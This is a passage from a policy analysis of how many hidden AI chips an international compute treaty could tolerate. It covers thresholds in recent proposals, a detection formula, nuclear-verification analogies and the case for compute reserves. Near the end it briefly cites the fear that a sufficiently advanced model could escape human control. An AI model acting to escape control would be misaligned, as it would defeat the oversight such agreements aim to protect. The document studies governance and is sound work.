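A run 2.2 times as large would be six months ahead, and one ten times as large would be 17 months ahead. These leads are probably too long for a program that has only extra chips, since part of each year's progress came from better algorithms and data. They could be too short if AI systems did much of the research, because a better model would then help its owner build the next one sooner.

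A government would care about how many months of lead a violation gave the violator, but inspectors cannot count those months. Setting a workable standard would probably mean deciding how long a lead the government could not accept, then converting that lead into a number of hidden chips.

### The limits in recent proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying limits on AI, only four of which gave thresholds. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The other three are Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The H100 counts in parentheses in the table assume 10^15 operations per second per chip.

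| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on further training of a finished model above | 10^23 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Monitoring or license for training runs above | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
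| Ban on clusters faster than | None given | None given | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |
| Monitoring or license for clusters above | 16 H100s | None given | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

The highest ban threshold in the table is a thousand times the lowest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The institute also expects algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a more capable model than it does today.

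The 16-chip limit is meant to bring every larger group of chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half speed, they would take about four years to reach the 10^24 ban but only about two weeks to pass the 10^22 threshold for monitoring. A small private cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule unnoticed while staying far below the ban.

The speed limits in the other proposals differ in how much protection they add. A cluster running at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the amount they would ban. At Aguirre's maximum speed, it would take less than four months. Miotti and colleagues' limit would delay a forbidden run even if inspectors misunderstood what the cluster was doing, but under Aguirre's, inspectors would have to recognize the run while it was under way.

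The threshold for the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft is far below the compute used in the largest current training runs. Their examples of models slightly above it are DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24. The largest known run as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold. Developers often do not publish these figures, so outsiders must estimate them. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable estimates for recent models. The largest runs of 2026 may have passed 10^27 FLOP, which is only twice the figure for Grok 4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed that much if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models.

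A training run just over the legal limit would not necessarily be a significant violation. If runs above 10^24 FLOP were banned, people could keep using existing models. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 would break the treaty, but with today's methods it would produce a model weaker than some already in service. If the limit were 10^27, a secret run of twice that size would be larger than any known run. A lower limit therefore leaves a wider margin between the smallest violation and a dangerous one, and Brown's double bind depended on the same kind of margin. But a low limit also forbids a great deal of ordinary AI development.

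### Whether compute can have a "significant quantity"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already uses a fixed threshold of this kind for each material, called a "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the agency's definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore explains that these figures allow for material lost in processing, so they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe them that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

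The significant quantity also determines how often inspectors visit, because they must come often enough that nobody could divert that much material between visits. Moore estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kilograms to 4 would require about twice as many inspections. Since the agency is short of money, any such change becomes a political dispute among its members.

No amount of compute obviously corresponds to the nuclear material needed for one bomb. A bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the amount of material it needs depends on physics, whereas AI models improve gradually and nobody knows at what point they become dangerous. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but were divided over what role training compute should play.

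Even if experts agreed on a dangerous capability, the compute needed to reach it would fall as algorithms improved. Suppose, for illustration, that it fell by a factor of three each year. A model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, about as much as today's largest known run, would take less than 10^24 after six years, which is below the threshold of Scher and colleagues' ban. The IAEA's rule for timing inspections would also become harder to apply. If a hidden cluster needed a year to finish a significant run at first, it would need four months a year later and about six weeks the year after that. The frequency of inspections would have to triple each year to give the same assurance.

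Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold must fall over time. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would slow the fall but require governments to enforce limits on research as well as chips. One group of analysts, cited by Ansari, wants the European Union to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The two recommendations are compatible because the rules have different aims. The European threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, so it has to rise as developers use more compute. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a certain capability needs a threshold that falls as reaching that capability takes less compute.

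The closest workable equivalent may be a figure that is updated every year. The parties could name an existing model and define a significant quantity as the compute needed that year to match it. A joint technical body would have to produce each year's estimate, and the IAEA's experience suggests that each revision would be contested, since a lower figure would mean more inspections. The body would also have to be created. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates an AI version of the agency's itemized inventories as currently low in feasibility because there is no central authority to demand the lists.

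### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hidden chips are useful even without training a new model, because they can run finished ones (inference). OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. With more chips, a country can run more copies of a model or run each copy longer on a problem. Daley notes that reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering, can gain new capabilities this way without another training run. A limit on hidden chips would cover this gain, which a limit on training would miss.

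Hidden chips would also avoid the decay that Nitze expected of untested SS-20s, because a country can use the chips every day in the building where it keeps them and would soon find out which ones had failed. Chips become outdated, but better software can make old ones more useful. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

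Nuclear weapons and AI differ more deeply in what protects a country when monitoring fails. In 2010 the US government could tolerate some hidden Russian warheads because its submarines at sea would survive an attack. No AI system provides the same protection. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly would have no similar reason for restraint. He therefore calls the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI "methodological, not strategic", meaning that people can learn how to think about monitoring from the nuclear record, but that record does not show that rivals will want an agreement.

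A country's nearest equivalent to the US upload hedge would be its declared chips. If it discovered another country's secret program, it could leave the agreement and use those chips to resume training. This would work well against a small lead that stayed small, but badly if AI systems could automate AI research, which Scher and colleagues think could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. A six-month lead might then be impossible to make up. Nuclear submarines would still deter a country with a modest lead in AI, but Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

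How much hidden compute is tolerable therefore depends heavily on whether a lead grows by itself, which better chip counts would not settle. Someone who expects it to grow will tolerate almost none, while someone who expects rivals to keep catching up within months can accept much more.

### Who would set the tolerance

Daley argues that the tolerance would be a political choice. He sees the numbers of inspections that Washington and Moscow proposed in the 1963 test ban talks as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and he expects AI limits to require the same kind of judgment. He imagines a US-Chinese agreement that requires each side to declare large training runs in advance. The two governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to find, with what probability and how quickly, and how to count a run spread over several places. Technical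 evidence would narrow the range of reasonable answers, but the governments would still have to choose among them.

Like Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification he draws on, Daley expects opponents to exploit the remaining uncertainty. They could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was unverifiable, and some of their demands would look like engineering requirements but be meant to block it.

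He also thinks the problem would reinforce itself. Monitors who check a training run could learn how a company builds its models or how quickly a country can mobilize its chips. Governments would restrict access to protect those secrets, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics would use that doubt to demand a higher standard, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Better analysis tools would not necessarily help, because a rival could use them to extract more secrets from the same data.

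The START debate shows that governments can sometimes stop this cycle. The United States accepted weak monitoring of cruise missiles to protect its bombers from close inspection, and the Joint Staff's view that the military risk was low gave officials a reason not to ask for more access. Daley likewise wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow from one. He adds, in line with Nitze's test, that monitors who discover a forbidden run only after the violator has finished the model and copied it have provided information but no warning.

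Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had read the nuclear record more hopefully. He looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian arms limits and test bans, and found that the strongest monitoring system in wide use in each group had no known major failures. Those systems followed weaker ones, as when the INF Treaty's inspections prepared the way for START's. He concluded that the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules through chips could be reduced to a level that governments had handled before. This would require secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an incomplete early system that governments could expand quickly when they wanted to.

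Baker's record mainly concerns detection. The United States detected Russia's banned cruise missile years before Russia deployed it and still failed to deny Moscow the benefit. Baker's account also gives a reason not to rely on a fixed number alone. Before the 1990s, the IAEA had defined its significant quantities, but its inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries declared. A precise figure for declared material could not reveal a secret program elsewhere, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspectors' visits.

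*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They also caution that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations does not show that the limit addresses the danger, which needs a separate analysis.

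Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. At half speed, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below the thresholds for Miotti and colleagues' ban and Aguirre's, but 20 times the 10^24 FLOP threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s could pass that threshold in a little over three weeks. Checks designed for the scale that Baker and colleagues consider would therefore suit a ban at 10^27 FLOP much better than one at 10^24, unless the governments decided that runs between those sizes were too small to matter.

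## Calculating how much undetected AI compute could be tolerated

Once governments have decided how large a secret training run would have to be to matter, an assessor can calculate how many hidden chips an agreement could tolerate. A number of hidden chips is tolerable if finishing that run on them would take longer than the other side would take to find them and respond. The inputs are rough, but they are enough to show which of the thresholds in current proposals could work, because those thresholds differ by factors of ten or more.

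### The formula

Let *C* be the size of the significant run in FLOP, *r* the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day, and *T* the number of days the violator has before someone stops it. In that time *H* hidden chips perform *r* × *H* × *T* FLOP. They cannot finish the run if their number stays below

*H* = *C* / (*r* × *T*)

Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, so the figures below are based on an H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. That gives 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

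The right value of *T* depends on whether monitors ever find the chips. If they find them late, *T* is the detection time plus the response time. The table uses 180 days, which could mean 90 days for each. If monitors never find the chips, nobody responds, and *T* is the whole life of the agreement, which is five years in the table.

| Significant run | Tolerable hidden chips (H100s) if found and stopped within 180 days | Tolerable hidden chips (H100s) if never found in five years |
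|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 16 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 160 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 16,000 |

Even the largest of these numbers is a small share of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If each were an H100, 160,000 would be 0.8 percent of them and 16,000 would be 0.08 percent.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s for chips outside monitored facilities, which is almost exactly the number needed to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in five years. But the same 16 chips could exceed their limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model in six months. The cluster limit therefore does much more to prevent the training of new models than the improvement of existing ones.

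A secret training run just over a ban's threshold need not be significant, so a low threshold makes the ban easier to verify. If governments banned runs above 10^24 FLOP but judged that only a run of 10^26 FLOP would give anyone a dangerous advantage, monitors would have to find and stop clusters of 16,000 chips within 180 days, instead of clusters of 160.

The figures in the table could be too high or too low. Scher and colleagues would count each 8-bit operation as a full one, so a violator that trained on 8-bit numbers would reach any limit twice as fast, which would halve every figure. The formula also covers only the final training run. A violator that had to hide its experiments too would need more compute, so the tolerance would be higher.

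### What monitors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in July 2026 that satellites can find most sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and must shed that much heat. Large cooling towers become economical at about this size, and they would look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

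The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is thin. It comes from a single program for recognizing data centers, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this weakness and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can.

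A state that deliberately concealed its sites could hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it had the chips. They think searching for data centers might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

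The next table uses these estimates to test each threshold. A threshold passes if the hidden cluster would not finish the significant run in time.

| Significant run | 10,000 chips, never found in five years | 100,000 chips, found and stopped within 180 days | 100,000 chips, never found in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Fails (done in 3 days) | Fails (7 hours) | Fails (7 hours) |
| 10^25 FLOP | Fails (29 days) | Fails (3 days) | Fails (3 days) |
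| 10^26 FLOP | Fails (289 days) | Fails (29 days) | Fails (29 days) |
| 10^27 FLOP | Passes (8 years) | Passes (289 days) | Fails (289 days) |

Only a threshold of 10^27 FLOP for a militarily significant run meets the effective verification standard in any of the cases considered. It meets the standard if no sites are concealed, because satellites would find the larger sites and the smaller ones would be too slow. It also meets it if a concealed site of 100,000 chips is found in time. It fails if a site with more than about 16,000 chips stays hidden for five years, which current estimates cannot rule out. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would meet the standard only if monitors could find sites well below 10,000 chips, or find 10,000-chip sites within a few months.

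These results count against the proposals with the lowest thresholds only if governments consider a training run just above the threshold significant. Scher and colleagues do want to stop such runs. Searching for buildings could not give enough assurance that none are happening, which is one reason they would require every country to locate its existing chips and move them into monitored facilities.

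Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its final data center. Chips that owners already have are harder to track. Of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

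The number of chips missing from the public count would have to fall at least sixfold, to 160,000 or fewer, before even the largest threshold passed. Governments could probably achieve some of this reduction, since Scher and colleagues would require manufacturers and distributors to hand over several years of sales records. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 of these chips 289 days, leaving some time to find them, but it would take 1 million of them only a month.

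Monitors can detect violations much more easily at declared sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that can identify training at a data center that claims to be only running finished models. Over a long run, the method caught most disguised training within a day. The most successful disguise went undetected for a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. With that disguise, a million H100s would need 56 days for a run that should take 29. Cheating at a declared site would therefore leave the other side several weeks to respond, if the host had allowed the meters in.

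### How fast the tolerance shrinks

Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 180-day tolerance for a run that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fall from 160,000 chips to 54,000 after one year, 18,000 after two and 6,000 after three. After about two and a half years, it would drop below 10,000 chips, the size that satellites can usually find.

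The five-year tolerance falls even faster, because a violator would gain by waiting. With compute needs falling threefold a year, a violator needs the fewest chips if it leaves them idle for about four years and trains during the last 11 months. About 970 H100s could then match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, compared with 16,000 if algorithms did not improve. Members of a five-year agreement therefore have to be able to detect much smaller clusters at the end than at the beginning, or keep lowering the amount of compute that counts as a significant run.

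A wide margin between the ban and the significant run would also shrink over time. In the earlier example, governments banned runs above 10^24 FLOP and considered 10^26 significant. After about four years, a run of 10^24 would achieve what had once taken 10^26, and the margin would be gone. Scher and colleagues also warn that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar jump would reduce a tolerance of 160,000 chips to about 22,000, perhaps with little warning.

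Better hardware also makes detection harder, because satellites detect a site by the power and cooling it needs, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. A 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 26,000 after two years and 105,000 after five. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, then in less than two years the 180-day tolerance for a run of 10^27 would fall below the smallest site that satellites can find. This assumes that the violator can get new chips. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, hidden sites would have only the chips they already had, and only the algorithms would improve.

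A violator could also divide its chips among many small sites and train one model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, or 100,000 in total. They expect this to cost more than training in one place, but not enough to deter a government. Their example assumes that splitting up the training requires 30 percent more hardware. At that rate, a violator would need about 42 such sites to do the work of 160,000 chips, but only four or five to do the work of 16,000 over five years.

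The tolerance therefore has to apply to all of a country's hidden chips together, and an estimate of the smallest site that satellites can find is not enough to show that an agreement passes. But every extra site is another chance for the country to make a mistake. If monitors had a 5 percent chance of finding any one site in a year, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of 42. The real chance could be a good deal lower, because one government would be hiding all the sites, probably in similar ways. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), inspecting a single site could produce evidence that exposes the rest, though no single method would defeat a determined state.

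### Detection speed and remaining doubt

The 180 days in the formula cover several steps. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes when a state applies the rules, when it commits itself to a record of what it did, when the other side checks that record, and when enforcement happens. The inspecting side wants short gaps between these steps, but the inspected side may want longer ones because older records reveal fewer secrets.

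Baker and colleagues estimate that most detection methods would find a violation about ten times sooner if inspectors checked ten times as often, at about ten times the cost. They add that faster detection helps little once political deliberation takes up most of the time. The formula also shows this limit. If detection and response each take 90 days and a significant run takes 10^27 FLOP, 160,000 hidden chips could be tolerated. Cutting detection to nine days raises that to about 290,000, but even instant detection would raise it only to 320,000, because the response would still take 90 days.

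Earlier treaties suggest that 90 days may be optimistic. The US government took about two and a half years to go from briefing Congress on Russia's banned cruise missile to formally finding a violation. If governments acted as slowly on a hidden cluster, the tolerance for 10^27 would fall to about 32,000 chips, even if detection were immediate.

Faster checks would not remove all doubt about compliance. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless monitoring system that covers only 80 percent of a country's hardware, and they consider it a political question whether the other 20 percent is tolerable. By the formula, if the country had 5 million H100s, the unmonitored million could finish even a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month. That gap would be tolerable only if the unmonitored hardware were much less useful for training, which Harack and colleagues recognize is possible, or if a run of that size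 did not matter.

Small measurement errors at declared sites could also exceed the tolerance. If meters measured the work of 20 million chips to within 1 percent, the work of up to 200,000 chips could go undetected, more than any figure in the first table. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips leave a margin of error, and they think these sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared use. They also note that a violator could combine a little hidden hardware with a little undeclared use of known hardware. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each at half of what the agreement can tolerate overall. For a run of 10^27, that would mean 80,000 hidden chips and the work of another 80,000 at declared sites.

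Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations of a fixed size, since chips and algorithms will keep improving. They think governments can instead use verification to monitor the most advanced AI while preparing defenses against what it can do. On this view, an agreement that failed the five-year test could still be useful if its members needed only two years to prepare.

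In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament center at Uppsala University in Sweden, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 past treaties. Inspectors from international organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors the treaty partners sent to each other. The researchers conclude that an AI agreement should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of things like power use and chip exports, and keep inspections for checking anomalies.

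This fits the formula, because an annual site visit could miss a month-long run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. A detection and response time of 180 days would last a whole six-month cycle.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using criteria such as the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors had. START scored 58.69, New START 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The researchers expect governments to resist equally deep access to AI systems, so an AI agreement would probably score lower than the US-Russian treaties. But the scores measure the written rules, not how quickly a government would learn of a violation. Russia refused inspections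 under New START even though the treaty has the second-highest score.

### What could deny the benefit

The ways to deny a violator the benefit of a covert run differ in how long they take and whether they affect a run already under way. The times in the table are estimates based partly on how earlier treaties worked.

| Response | Effect on a covert run under way | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | None by itself | Days |
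| Inspect the suspected site | Confirms the run if the host allows entry | Days to weeks |
| Demand a shutdown of declared chips | None, because the run uses undeclared ones | Days |
| Impose sanctions or tighter export controls | Little, because the violator already has the chips | Months to years |
| Suspend the agreement and resume training | Reduces the violator's lead but does not stop its run | Any notice period, plus weeks or months of training |
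| Sabotage or attack the site | Could stop it | Possibly days, at the risk of war |

When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification. The side that asked could then investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, and in an extreme case insist that some or all declared clusters shut down. This order makes sense for declared sites, where a shutdown would end the suspected violation. For a hidden site, each step uses up warning time without slowing the run.

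An inspection would be the most useful early step because it could quickly show whether a violation was under way. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data center can tell at once what it is. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. But the state would still gain time by refusing, and the presumption would not stop its run.

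Governments may also be reluctant to request inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but Baker and colleagues note that no member has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the influence of powerful states that protect violators. They propose that anomalies in the monitoring data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

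Scher and colleagues' draft could have the opposite problem. An Executive Council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China, must approve challenge inspections, and its members must agree on any action. Read on their own, these rules would let either government block an inspection of its own sites. But in an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body could lower the compute thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. That would help against a new algorithm but not against a government that was already ignoring the limits.

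Sanctions and export controls would mainly prevent the violator from expanding its program. Announcing them in advance could deter cheating, but a state willing to accept them would finish its run before they hurt. Baker and colleagues include cyber and military attacks among the possible responses, and Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a forbidden project if milder measures failed. An attack might be the only response that could stop a run at an undeclared site without the host's consent. But an attack between nuclear-armed states could cause a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, so the threat might not be credible.

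The remaining option is for the injured country to resume its own training. If the treaty required six months' notice to withdraw, as the INF Treaty did, the notice period would use up the whole 180 days before training could legally begin. New START required three months. An AI agreement that relied on this response would have to let countries suspend its limits within days of a serious violation, which would also make it easier for a country to leave on a pretext.

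### A reserve of compute

A country's declared chips could serve as its upload hedge. They could do ordinary work, such as running finished models, until a violation came to light.

The size of the reserve a country needs depends mostly on how quickly it acts. Suppose that a violator has 50,000 hidden H100s and is aiming for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would take 579 days. The other country discovers the run on day 400 and takes 60 days to decide to resume training. It then needs about 244,000 H100s to complete a run of the same size in the 119 days before the violator finishes. It would need about 170,000 if it decided in 10 days, and about a million if it took 150.

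Large AI companies already have that many chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 17 days. A country with a company of that size would probably have enough chips to respond if it could take them over quickly and had not dismantled them.

But the violator would have declared chips too, and once caught it would have little reason not to use them. In the same example, suppose that each country has a million declared H100s. On day 400 the violator has done 69 percent of its run, and if it can move the rest to its declared chips, it finishes in about nine more days. The other country takes 60 days to decide and 29 to train, so it finishes about 80 days after the violator. If it decided in 10 days, the gap would be about 30 days. The reserve can therefore limit the violator's lead but not eliminate it, and each day the other country spends deciding adds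 a day to the gap. The harm from an 80-day gap depends on whether a lead in AI grows by itself.

Besides reserve chips, the country would have to keep training code, data and experienced staff ready throughout the agreement. This would be awkward under Scher and colleagues' draft, which restricts research and limits larger training runs to approved methods. A company that had not trained a large model for several years might need months to get started, while the hidden program's staff would have stayed in practice. Those months would count as response time.

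Monitoring equipment could slow the injured country's response. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that run only with a license, which would make it harder for a violator to use its declared chips. The licenses would also delay the injured country's use of its reserve unless it could issue its own. Harack and colleagues also note that a state leaving an agreement could seize any hardware on its territory. A dependable reserve would therefore have to be kept in the injured country, but the violator would probably have its declared chips on its own territory too.

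Governments could make the reserve safer by keeping some of it switched off, with cameras to confirm that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten, following Scher and colleagues, include verified shutdown as a fallback for chips whose use inspectors cannot check. Turning the chips back on would then be a warning, as the 48-hour notices of new missiles were under New START. But keeping chips idle would be expensive, because their owner would lose the income from them.

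Scher and colleagues recognize the opposite danger, that leaving chips in place may make breakout too quick for others to prevent. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing models, and they hope strong monitoring and willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

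The choice depends on the agreement's purpose. If each government mainly fears that the other will get ahead, a reserve can limit the benefit of cheating, as the upload hedge did. If they fear that a sufficiently advanced model could escape human control, as Scher and colleagues do, a second secret run would not undo the harm of the first and might add to it. Those governments would need to stop the violator's run instead of matching it, and they would have more reason to dismantle chips than to keep them in reserve.
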